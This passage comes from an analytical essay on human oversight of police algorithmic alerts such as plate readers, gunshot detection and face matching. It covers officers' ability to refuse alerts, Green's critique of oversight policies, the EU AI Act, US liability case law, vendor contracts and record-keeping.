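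A police department could use the same method if chance largely determined who received an alert. Suppose two squads cover the same streets on alternating nights, and each gets 1,000 plate alerts. The first squad acts on all of them and finds 200 stolen cars. The second acts on 670 and finds 190. Since the alerts should be similar, the second squad probably missed about ten stolen cars among the 330 alerts it ignored, which gives it the same score as group C. The comparison fails if officers can choose their alerts, or if one squad works mostly at weekends.

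### Whether the system changed the decision

Even a good discrimination score doesn't show how much the software influenced officers, because they might have stopped the same people without it. The best way to measure that influence is to withhold the system's output at random, as the Copenhagen researchers did with dispatchers, and compare the decisions officers make with and without it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of this kind with judges, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received an algorithm's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of mistaken releases and mistaken detentions did not differ significantly from those of judges without recommendations. Disagreement in the other 30% of cases therefore doesn't show that judges with an algorithm decide more accurately than judges alone, even if it might reflect healthy independence.

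Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the wider research that judges rely too much on algorithmic tools, and one study found that the tools' influence declined over time. A police department can't assume the same of its officers, who have less time to decide and may be in danger. It could run its own trial, starting by withholding alerts for expired registrations, since police can still find the car's owner the next day. But it shouldn't withhold reports of gunfire from officers who might save a wounded person.

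## Giving officers the means to refuse an alert

Officers can correct a system's mistakes only if they can refuse to act on its alerts. Refusal is usually partial. An officer may drive to a gunshot alert and then decline to detain the man standing nearest, or follow a listed car without stopping it. A reviewer therefore has to check separately whether officers can refuse each action.

### Five conditions for a real decision

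To make a real decision about an alert, an officer needs time, skill, evidence that doesn't come from the system, authority to decline, and assurance that they won't be punished for declining with good reason. The authority to decline is of little use without time to check the alert and evidence to check it against.

| Condition | Practical test | Sign of failure | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
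| Time | Time the check in an exercise, then compare it with the gap between alert and action in real logs | Officers usually act before they could have finished checking | Slower responses, including to real emergencies |
| Independent evidence | Ask what the officer could look at that would be different if the alert were wrong | Every check leads back to the same picture or recording | Almost nothing for reading a plate, but staff wages if someone has to phone the scene |
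| Skill | Give officers test alerts with known answers | They act on right and wrong alerts about equally often | Training, repeated as skills fade and software changes |
| Authority to decline | Ask officers, sergeants and dispatchers separately who may decline | Their answers differ, or nobody can remember a refusal | A new rule in the manual, and some correct alerts that officers refuse |
| No penalty for declining with reasons | Follow up refusals that turned out to be mistaken | Only officers who decline have to explain themselves | Supervisors' time, and public criticism when a refusal goes wrong |

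Checking alerts more carefully takes less time than departments may fear. If two officers spend two more minutes checking each of 1,000 alerts, the extra checks take about 67 officer-hours in total. When somebody is bleeding, the delay matters more than the total hours, but part of the check can happen while officers are on the way. New York officers took three minutes to reach the scene of a gunshot alert, which is long enough for a dispatcher to look for a matching 911 call.

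Independent evidence also depends on whether people see the system's output before they judge for themselves. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people anchor on a system's output and notice whatever agrees with it. One remedy is to have people form their own view first. A patrol officer can't do this when the alert is the reason for going, but a reviewer can. For example, a school's safety staff could look at the camera image and type what they think the person is holding before the software shows its label, "gun". Sterz and colleagues note that people like a system less when it makes them think first, so staff may press to see the label from the start.

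The last condition is the easiest to undermine by accident. Departments that want a record of overrides often require a report for each one. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let a bad output stand if they doubt they could justify the override. But if officers gave no reasons, auditors would have no explanations to review. A better rule is to require a short reason whether the officer acts or declines, so that both choices take the same effort. An officer can give a reason such as "Plate matches, wrong state" over the radio in a few seconds.

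Protection also has to cover reasonable refusals that turn out badly. A policy that protected only correct refusals would not have reassured the English chief inspector who feared being asked why he had ignored a high score. Protection shouldn't extend to officers who refuse an alert without checking it, so supervisors should compare a sample of officers' reasons with the video.

### Permission and evidence do different jobs

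Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat oversight as a signal detection problem in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell two things apart and how readily they give one answer over the other. Time, evidence and skill help an officer tell correct alerts from incorrect ones, while authority and freedom from punishment make the officer more willing to refuse them.

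A small model shows why officers need both the freedom to decline an alert and better evidence for judging it. Suppose we score how convincing each alert looks to an officer. Wrong alerts average 0 and right ones average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The officer acts on every alert that scores above a threshold. An officer who fears discipline sets the threshold at −1, while one who is free to decline sets it at 0. Better evidence raises the average for right alerts to 2. These numbers are illustrative.

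| Officer's situation | Acts on wrong alerts | Acts on right alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Fears discipline, weak evidence | 84% | 98% |
| Free to decline, weak evidence | 50% | 84% |
| Free to decline, better evidence | 50% | 98% |

Permission to refuse alerts prevents many mistaken actions on its own, but it also raises the share of correct alerts the officer refuses from 2% to 16%. With better evidence, the officer avoids just as many mistakes and still acts on nearly every correct alert. A police chief who changes the manual to allow refusals but gives officers nothing to check is accepting more missed crimes in return for fewer wrongful stops. That may be reasonable for expired registrations but not for shootings.

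### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

The best-known critic of human oversight doubts that such improvements would be enough. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument against them has five steps:

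1. Governments adopt algorithms that they would not trust to decide alone, on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. That person protects the public only by accepting good outputs and rejecting bad ones.
3. Research shows that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore leaves much of the harm in place.
5. It also reassures the public and shifts blame from leaders and vendors to front-line staff, so it makes flawed tools look legitimate.

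The argument depends mostly on its third step. Green cites studies in which people followed wrong advice and rejected good advice, and explanations sometimes made them trust wrong answers more. Training reduced automation bias but did not remove it. He also cites the early London trials of live face matching, where officers judged matches correct about three times as often as they actually were.

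Those trials support a weaker claim than Green needs, because the same officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence shows that unaided oversight is usually poor, but not that it is always worthless.

How well people oversee an algorithm depends on the task. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, so overseeing a machine is harder than doing the job it took over. This is convincing for a risk score or a face match, but not for a license plate alert, because an officer behind the car can read seven characters at least as well as the camera did. Officers who detain drivers after misreads have usually skipped this easy check, a problem their department can address.

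Green adds that if an algorithm needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That goes too far when officers can easily reject wrong alerts. A plate reader whose alerts are mostly wrong can still find stolen cars that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, provided that officers read the plate themselves before taking any action against the driver.

Axon's advice to police departments on AI products, quoted by the ACLU, includes reminding officers that "they are responsible for making the final decisions". This is sensible, but a reminder doesn't show a city whether its officers catch errors.

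### Green's remedy and the replies to it

Green would require an agency to justify a tool publicly, in writing, before using it. He would rule out some uses, including police face recognition, however accurate the tool is. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can largely automate it. In mixed cases, people should still decide, using the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

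The experiments would start with members of the public in a laboratory, move on to the staff who would use the tool, and continue as monitoring after it went live. Then the public or an elected body would have to approve the justification.

A 14-officer department cannot run that programme. Langer, Lazar and Baum write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may not work, while testing real people in varied settings takes a lot of resources. Small departments could share a trial at a state police academy, since many of them buy the same products.

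Sterz and colleagues reply that it is too early to dismiss human oversight when hardly anybody has said what would make it effective. They propose that an overseer needs four things: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (being fit to decide and follow through), and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). Because the first three are also the conditions for moral responsibility, Sterz and colleagues summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

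This fits the five conditions fairly well. Authority gives an officer causal power, while time, evidence and skill give epistemic access. The threat of punishment can distort an officer's intentions. Self-control is an addition that a reviewer might otherwise overlook. An officer at the end of a double shift may have every other advantage and still be unable to concentrate.

The reply only partly answers Green, because it is a conceptual paper and doesn't show that any police force has met the requirements it names. But the two positions are compatible: a city can use the requirements to decide what to look for, and Green is right that the department should have to show that they are met. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for this research, provides a suitable standard of proof: oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This standard covers the risks that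 people introduce by intervening as well as those from the software.

### What helps people use their own judgement

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 children's services practitioners in the United States and the United Kingdom about three tools that flagged children at risk. Nine combined the tool's output with their own judgement, which she calls "artificing". Five ignored the tool and one deferred to it. Two people fell into more than one group.

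Those who combined the two tended to share five things:

- They understood what data the tool used and what it was predicting.
- They accepted that human judgement has limits.
- They thought the tool was useful.
- They could suggest changes to it.
- It usually confirmed what they expected.

Snow considers the last of these a bad reason to trust a tool because it looks like confirmation bias. Seven of the nine who combined the tool with their own judgement also showed signs of bias in her test cases. Several said they would be more cautious about a child the tool rated low risk after hearing that a similar case had wrongly ended with no further action the week before.

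Letting users suggest changes is the easiest measure for police departments to copy. One practitioner complained repeatedly that a tool's data were out of date, saw nothing change, and stopped using it. She had once visited a school about a child the tool had flagged and learned that the child had died. Another practitioner, who knew about the same fault but had joined a pilot to fix it, kept using the tool carefully. Departments could give officers a button for reporting bad hotlist entries and tell them what happened to each report.

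Snow's study has limits. Staff at two of the four sites were not yet using their tool in everyday work, so they were describing what they expected to do. The one practitioner who deferred to the tool had said earlier in her interview that risk flags would not guide her decision. But she said she would investigate immediately when Snow described a child who had five flags but had raised no concerns in person. Snow also points out that nobody has shown that combining the tool with judgement improves decisions. Her interviewees worked from files and home visits, and had more time than an officer making a traffic stop.

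Dittmann, Dobson and Schweitzer, in *How behavioral science interventions can disrupt the cycle of bias*, describe a loop in which a tool gives police officers biased information, the officers respond in a biased way, and their reports feed the bias back into the tool. They suggest more detailed reports, along with training and prompts that encourage officers to think deliberately, approach people with empathy and ask for the other person's account. After a plate alert, an officer could simply ask the driver, "Has this car been reported stolen before?", which might reveal an out-of-date entry. These proposals are a framework that police would still have to test with real alerts.

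The best evidence that this kind of training can work comes from a randomised trial in Chicago, though it did not involve alerts. J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025) reports that 1,059 officers took a course of four sessions, each four hours long, while 1,011 others took the department's usual training. The course taught officers to manage stress, recognise their own assumptions and look for other explanations of what they saw.

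| Per 1,000 officers per month | Usual training | New course |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of non-lethal force | 38 | 29 |
| Discretionary arrests, such as for disorderly conduct | 37 | 28 |

Officers who took the course were no less active. In simulations, they became more likely to fire at people who posed a direct threat, but they did not fire more often overall. So they had become better at telling situations apart, not just more reluctant to act. The fall in force is statistically less certain than the fall in arrests, and the effects faded over the following year.

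The course cost $807 to $864 per officer, or a little over $400,000 for a department of 500. J-PAL estimates that fewer days off for injury saved $1,057 per officer within four months. A department that uses alerts could add exercises with false alerts to a course like this, and should expect to repeat the course.

### Xinjiang, where the system assigned the work

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in China's Xinjiang region, is an extreme example of leaving officers no room to refuse. Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse engineered the mobile app that connects officials to the platform. The organisation describes the surveillance as illegal and part of a campaign that has subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression.

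*China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports that the platform picked out people for officials to investigate, sometimes for lawful behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity. Supervisors used the app to assign these checks and monitor how well officials carried them out. Officials recorded what they found, so they exercised some judgement about each person, but they had little say in whether to question that person.

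An ordinary alert indicates that something may need attention. The Xinjiang platform turned its output into tasks for particular officials, who were required to investigate a person, and recorded whether they had done so. American rules that officers "shall respond" to gunshot alerts also make the first step compulsory, but that step is to go to a location. In Cleveland, for example, officers need further evidence before they search anyone.

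The five conditions would not have made this system acceptable. Officials with more time and better training might have carried out the repression more efficiently. Green makes the same point about oversight in general, that catching a tool's errors does not fix its unjust purpose.

An ordinary police department could easily have a dashboard that ranks officers by the share of alerts they answer. Every refusal then counts against them, even if the manual lets them decline. Auditors should ask to see the performance measures as well as the rules.

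### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as the circumstances call for it, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
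- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a police force, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, Articles 14 and 26 cover skill and authority quite well, but they don't expressly guarantee an officer enough time, or protection after a reasonable refusal. Sterz and colleagues observe that Article 14 requires an understanding of the output but doesn't mention the input. An officer who doesn't know how old a hotlist entry is may interpret the match correctly and still be wrong.

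The duty concerning automation bias is weaker than it sounds, because a provider might satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning that changes nobody's behaviour. In the flight-simulator research, even explicit training about the bias only partly reduced it.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police forces could therefore be exempt in the situations where a wrong match does most harm, so anyone reviewing a force's oversight needs to check the national law.

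A second reviewer helps only if the two people make different mistakes. In the early London trials, officers stopped people after about 47% of wrong matches. If two reviewers each accepted 47% of wrong matches independently, both would accept about 22% (0.47 × 0.47). If the same resemblance fooled both, the figure would stay near 47%. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as the wanted person's height or custody record, is likely to help more than another look at the same two pictures.

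These duties do not yet bind police forces. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Slovenia's regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that date for biometric systems and notes a grace period for some existing ones. The Act's separate ban on most live face matching by police in public places already applies.

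Annex III covers remote face matching and software that prioritizes emergency calls. It doesn't list plate readers or gunshot detectors, so it's unclear whether Article 14 applies when a European force uses them.

### American rules and a British deliberation

Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition requires "meaningful human review" of government decisions that seriously affect people. It briefly defines such review as review by someone with training and the authority to change the decision, although Green complains that none of the policies he surveyed defines "meaningful". The definition covers only two of the five conditions, so an officer with training and authority would satisfy it even with ten seconds to decide and no evidence besides the alert.

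Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulates the purchase of surveillance technology instead of individual decisions made with it. Under its 2018 ordinance, a city department must publish a report on the technology's proposed uses and effects, which the council discusses at a public meeting, and get the council's approval before using it. The second stage of Green's remedy follows this model. The review's value depends on what the report contains, so councillors should ask for evidence of how officers handled false alerts in a test. Approval alone is not enough. In New Orleans, live face alerts reached officers' phones without first being checked by the examiners the city's ordinance required.

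People outside the police can also help decide which uses of AI are acceptable. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day meeting in the UK of 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics. In small groups, they rated 13 uses as low, medium or unacceptable risk, paying particular attention to racial bias.

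The paper says that participants rejected three uses outright, but its table of ratings shows that groups disagreed about two of them. Every group that rated predicting who will reoffend found it unacceptable. Three of five groups rejected AI advice on whether to continue an investigation, and two of five rejected predicting who will become a victim.

Participants were more willing to accept tools that gave officers extra information than tools that seemed likely to replace officers' judgement. They rated live face matching as medium risk, on conditions that included using it only for serious crimes, checking watchlists for bias and publishing the results. They also complained that people propose human oversight as a safeguard without explaining how it would work.

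Jorgensen and colleagues recruited mostly through a police programme on racial disparities, so the results don't represent public opinion. The method is still useful to a city because participants raised basic questions, such as whether the tool works, before anyone had signed a contract.

### When the conditions cannot be met

If officers lack only the time to check an alert, the department can slow the response. Fewer than 1% of Baltimore County's school gun alerts required anyone to notify the police, so a one-minute check would delay about one necessary response for every 99 unnecessary ones it could prevent. Officers can still drive to the scene quickly, then stop at a distance and look before they approach anyone. But if there is good evidence that somebody is wounded, waiting may be fatal.

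If officers have no real authority to decline, the department can send the information without an instruction. A gunshot alert for a single bang with no 911 call could go to a crime-centre analyst, or onto a list of places to search for casings in daylight. This frees officers to deal with other calls. The alert can still do harm, because an officer who has read "gunfire" may see the next person on that street differently. And if supervisors later criticise officers for not going, the alert becomes an instruction again.

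If officers have no independent way to check an alert and a mistake would be serious, the department should not deploy the system for that purpose. Training could not have taught a Fresno officer what a yellow rating on a house meant. A department can still use a system for safer purposes. For example, it can send officers to gunshot alerts to look for victims and casings but forbid them to detain anyone because of the alert alone.

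A police force can also stop using a system after it has gone live. Essex Police paused its live face matching in March 2026 after a commissioned study found that the system performed significantly differently for Black people.

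## Establishing who answers for a wrong alert

When a wrong alert harms someone, the public tends to blame the officer, even if the officer had no means of catching the error. American law can produce the opposite mistake by excusing the officer for relying on the system and then holding nobody else responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the idea to people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. In her examples, blaming these people protects the technology's reputation.

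During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators relied on an indirect reading that was wrong. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected when its speed sensors iced over. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, so any failure after that counts as the pilot's. Police alerts can lead to the same reasoning. If a vendor defines its product as a source of leads for somebody to check, the product has worked whenever it sends a lead, and every wrongful stop counts as human error. After the Kenwood incident,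 the vendor said its process had worked as intended, while a legal group raised the possibility of dismissing the principal.

Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients in the 1980s, blame fell on the manufacturer because the technicians could not see the fault. Those accidents also became public slowly, after months of inquiries. But within days of a self-driving Uber killing a pedestrian in 2018, a police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators described the software failures two months later. A city should therefore get the vendor's log and the dispatch record before it comments on an officer's conduct.

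The idea also does not excuse everyone who works with a machine. The sergeant in the San Francisco plate case had plenty of control, because he could have read four more characters on the license plate.

### Relying on a colleague's information

Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability. In American law, the starting point for an officer who acts on someone else's information is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Hensley* (1985). An informant told police in St. Bernard, Ohio, that Thomas Hensley had driven the getaway car in a robbery, and they sent a "wanted flyer" to nearby departments. Police in Covington, Kentucky, who didn't know what the informant had said, stopped Hensley because of the flyer and found guns in the car.

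The court unanimously upheld the stop. Officers may rely on a flyer if the department that issued it had reasonable suspicion, and they may do roughly what that department could have done itself. If the department lacked reasonable suspicion, the stop is unlawful, but the officers may still have a good-faith defence if the person they stopped sues them. The court reasoned that officers "must often act swiftly" and can't be expected to cross-examine their colleagues.

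Under *Hensley*, a court looks to the source of the information, where it can ask a person what they knew. In that case, the officer who wrote the flyer testified about his informant. A court can't question a sensor this way, so it would need a substitute, and the best one is how often similar alerts have proved right.

A plate alert comes from both the agency that listed the car and the camera that read the plate, but only the agency is a colleague in *Hensley*'s sense. In Roseville, the cameras had misread the plate in 71% of alerts. A 29% chance that the camera was right might be enough for reasonable suspicion if the alert were all an officer could know. But an officer can read a plate in seconds, so the argument from speed is weak here. It is stronger for a gunshot alert, which nobody can check quickly.

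*Hensley* also implies that repeating an alert doesn't strengthen it. If a dispatcher relays a camera detection as "person with a gun", the grounds for a stop are still only as strong as the detection and whatever the officer sees on arrival.

### Evidence found through a database error

American courts sometimes exclude evidence that police found through an unlawful search, mainly to deter such searches. The Supreme Court limited this rule by a 5–4 vote in *Herring v. United States* (Roberts, 2009). In 2004, an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked whether Bennie Dean Herring was wanted. A neighbouring county's database showed a warrant, so officers arrested him and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within 15 minutes, a clerk looking for the paper copy discovered that the warrant had been recalled five months earlier, but this was too late to prevent the arrest.

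The court assumed that the arrest was unlawful but still admitted the evidence. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that excluding it would do little to deter an isolated, negligent error by someone not involved in the arrest. Under the full opinion, available on FindLaw, courts can still exclude evidence because of deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and sometimes because of "recurring or systemic negligence". Roberts added that relying on a warrant system with proven systemic errors might be reckless.

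When a system has a known error rate, its wrong alerts are hard to treat as isolated mistakes. In Los Angeles, 161 plate alerts in two months correctly matched the list but led to cars that were not stolen, which is more than two a day. A department that knows one in 100 of its face matches will be wrong may still have taken reasonable care if its officers check identification before arresting anyone. The case for negligence is much stronger if a simple check would have caught the error and the department knew that officers were skipping it.

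*Herring* also gives departments a reason not to count their errors, since a defendant has to show that the errors are systemic. Roberts thought the fear that departments would deliberately keep officers ignorant was unfounded, because courts could still exclude evidence when police were reckless. That safeguard depends on someone having error figures, and Peoria's police, for example, kept no record of how many gunshot alerts were false. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the risk of losing evidence makes managers monitor the systems they install. The Dale County database in Herring's case had no routine accuracy checks.

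Excluding evidence does nothing for an innocent driver held at gunpoint, because the police found nothing to exclude. That driver has to sue.

### Qualified immunity

Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages personally unless they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable official would have known about. It covers reasonable mistakes, including what the Ninth Circuit (2023) called "a reasonable mistake of law".

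*Jason Killinger v. Reno Police Officer R. Jager* (Keyser-Cooper, 2026) describes a false match involving Killinger, a lorry driver. In September 2023, a casino in Reno, Nevada, told police that its face-matching software had positively identified him as a man it had barred for sleeping there. Killinger's driving licence gave a different name from the barred man's, but Officer Richard Jager decided that he was one man with two identities and arrested him.

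In March 2026, Judge Miranda Du found that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest but let Killinger add the city as a defendant, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*. Cities don't have qualified immunity, but a plaintiff must show that a policy or custom caused the violation. Reno had no policy on face matches. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager testified that the department's custom was to accept face matches from reputable businesses. Jager has since attended training and said he would not make the same decision again.

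When immunity is applied to alerts, the same arrest may be a reasonable mistake for an untrained officer but an unreasonable one for an officer who knows how often the software is wrong. A department that doesn't teach its officers the error rate therefore makes mistakes more likely while giving those officers a better defence. That is a good reason to let people sue the city as well as the officer.

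A lawsuit can also fail before the court reaches the question of immunity. In August 2025, a judge called the arrest of a woman named Woodruff in Detroit troubling but dismissed her case against the officer who had prepared the warrant, because she had not shown a lack of probable cause (Michigan Public, 2025). Police had run petrol station video through face matching and put her photograph in a line-up, where the victim of a carjacking picked her out. The victim's choice was not independent of the software, which searches for similar faces and so tends to put a lookalike in the line-up. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

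Immunity has limits. In September 2025, a federal judge refused it to officers in Broward County, Florida, who had allegedly overlooked obvious signs that they were arresting the wrong woman. Institute for Justice's *Victory* (2025), a press release from the plaintiff's side, says she spent three days in jail. No software was to blame in that case, but the judge's reasoning would also apply to an officer who ignored that a car's number plate was plainly different from the one in the alert.

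### Who can be held to account

| Who | What they control | How they may answer for it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | The last check, and how to approach | Discipline or a lawsuit | Immunity, or a misleading message |
| Dispatcher | The wording, and which doubts to pass on | Discipline | Often no record of what they knew |
| Department or city | The choice of system, rules, training and staffing | A lawsuit, or the council's budget vote | The plaintiff must prove a policy or custom |
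| Vendor | The threshold, the company's own review and the display | Contract penalties or a lawsuit | Disclaimers, and the difficulty of proving what caused the harm |

The department usually deserves the closest scrutiny, because it chooses the system and decides whether officers have the time and training to check its alerts. Unlike an officer, it can also negotiate with the vendor.

### What a vendor contract covers

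The City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025) sets out terms for five more years of ShotSpotter at about $531,000 a year. The company, SoundThinking, guarantees that it will detect 90% of most kinds of outdoor gunfire and locate it within 25 metres, review 90% of incidents in under 60 seconds, and keep the service available 99.9% of the time. The agreement sets no limit on false alerts, although city staff had recommended ShotSpotter over a competitor partly because its human reviewers make false alerts less likely.

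Read literally, the penalty clause applies only in a quarter when the company misses at least two of the three standards. The company could fail to detect enough gunfire all year and owe nothing if it met the other two standards. The penalty is a free week at a later renewal, worth about $10,200. The city's better option is to leave, which it can do on 30 days' notice with a refund for the unused time.

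Under the agreement, Sacramento also "expressly assumes all risks and liability" for police responses to alerts, including any deaths or injuries. Another clause requires the company to compensate the city for harm caused by the company's own "error, or omission", which might cover a reviewer who mistakes a firework for a gun. But the clause about police responses is in an addendum that prevails if the two clauses conflict. The company's total liability is capped at twice the annual fee, about $1.06 million, or its available insurance if that is greater.

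A person whom police wrongly stop can't enforce the agreement, but because they didn't sign it, it doesn't prevent them from suing the company. They would still have to prove, for example, that the company was negligent and that its negligence caused their injury.

Other vendors use similar language. Siemens' *Shooter Detection Products Addendum* (2020) disclaims liability for the events its products are meant to detect and their consequences. Flock's *Services Agreement* with Medina, Washington, disclaims warranties and limits liability.

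Vendors have a reasonable case for some of these terms. SoundThinking doesn't decide whether an officer draws a gun, and if it had to pay for every mistaken shooting, it would charge far more. But it controls how its reviewers classify sounds. A fairer contract would hold the city responsible for police tactics and make the company pay when false alerts exceed an agreed share of a random sample.

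### What to record

To reconstruct a decision, a reviewer needs:

- the alert exactly as the officer saw it, with any picture or sound
- its score, what the score measures, and any change a human reviewer made
- the times when each person received, opened, passed on or cancelled it
- the messages people passed on, in their original words
- what the officer checked and found
- the officer's reason for acting or declining.

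The wording of an alert matters because it can convey more certainty than the reviewer had. Under Sacramento's agreement, when a reviewer is unsure whether a sound was gunfire, officers receive an alert labelled "Probable Gunfire". The history of changes to an alert matters too. In the Williams case, an employee had changed an alert's label from firework to gunshot. Sacramento can access the change history and audio for its alerts only while it subscribes, so it should download both after any serious incident.

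A score also needs an explanation, because a reader could easily take a "93% match" for a 93% chance of guilt. Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* reports that an officer's notes described a similarity score that way in the case of Robert Dillon. Police arrested Dillon over a crime in a Florida city he says he had never visited, and he is suing three agencies, according to ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

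Sometimes the record leaves out the software. A Louisiana sheriff's office obtained warrants for a man named Reid by citing "a credible source", without mentioning face matching. A judge who doesn't know that the source is software can't ask how often it is wrong. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that Reid later received a $200,000 settlement. Records can also be missing because someone blocked them. In the Reno case, a detective testified that she was ordered not to write a report after she concluded that the arrest was wrong, according to the AI Incident Database.

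### How a missing entry changes the finding

In an invented incident, camera software flags a possible handgun outside a shop at 9:40 pm. At 9:41, a crime-centre analyst opens the picture and types "may be a phone". At 9:42, a dispatcher radios "male with a handgun". An officer arrives at 9:46, orders the man to the ground at gunpoint and finds a phone.

| What the log contains | Likely finding |
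|---|---|
| Every entry, including that nobody sent the officer the picture or the note | The dispatch centre failed to pass on a written doubt, and the officer could not have known about it |
| Everything except the analyst's note | The software made an isolated error, and everyone acted reasonably |
| The note, but no record of what reached the officer | Either the officer ignored the doubt or never received it |

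Without the analyst's note, nobody answers for the mistake, and the dispatch centre has no reason to change how it passes on doubts. If nobody recorded what reached the officer, a police chief could blame or excuse the officer, and no one could prove the chief wrong.

### Whether officers should justify following an alert

If officers must give a reason for following an alert as well as for declining one, neither choice is easier. The reason also shows the reviewer whether the officer had any grounds besides the alert, since an officer who had none can write only "system alert."

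One objection is speed, for the reason the court gave in *Hensley*. Officers who expect to defend every response may hesitate when somebody is bleeding. They may also enter a stock phrase as their reason. Even sincere reasons can be wrong. In Taylor's simulator experiment, no officer mentioned the dispatch message that had affected their decisions. A written reason could also turn the officer into a moral crumple zone by making a decision the department effectively dictated look like a personal choice.

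These objections are strongest for the decision to drive to a scene, which department rules often make compulsory, and much weaker for detaining, searching or pointing a gun at someone. Under American law, officers are already expected to give specific facts for a stop, and they can record them afterwards. In Chicago's records for 2020 and early 2021, police responded to about 97 gunshot alerts a day, but only about two a day led to a recorded stop. Officers would need little time to record a reason for each of those stops, and supervisors could compare each reason with the log and the video.
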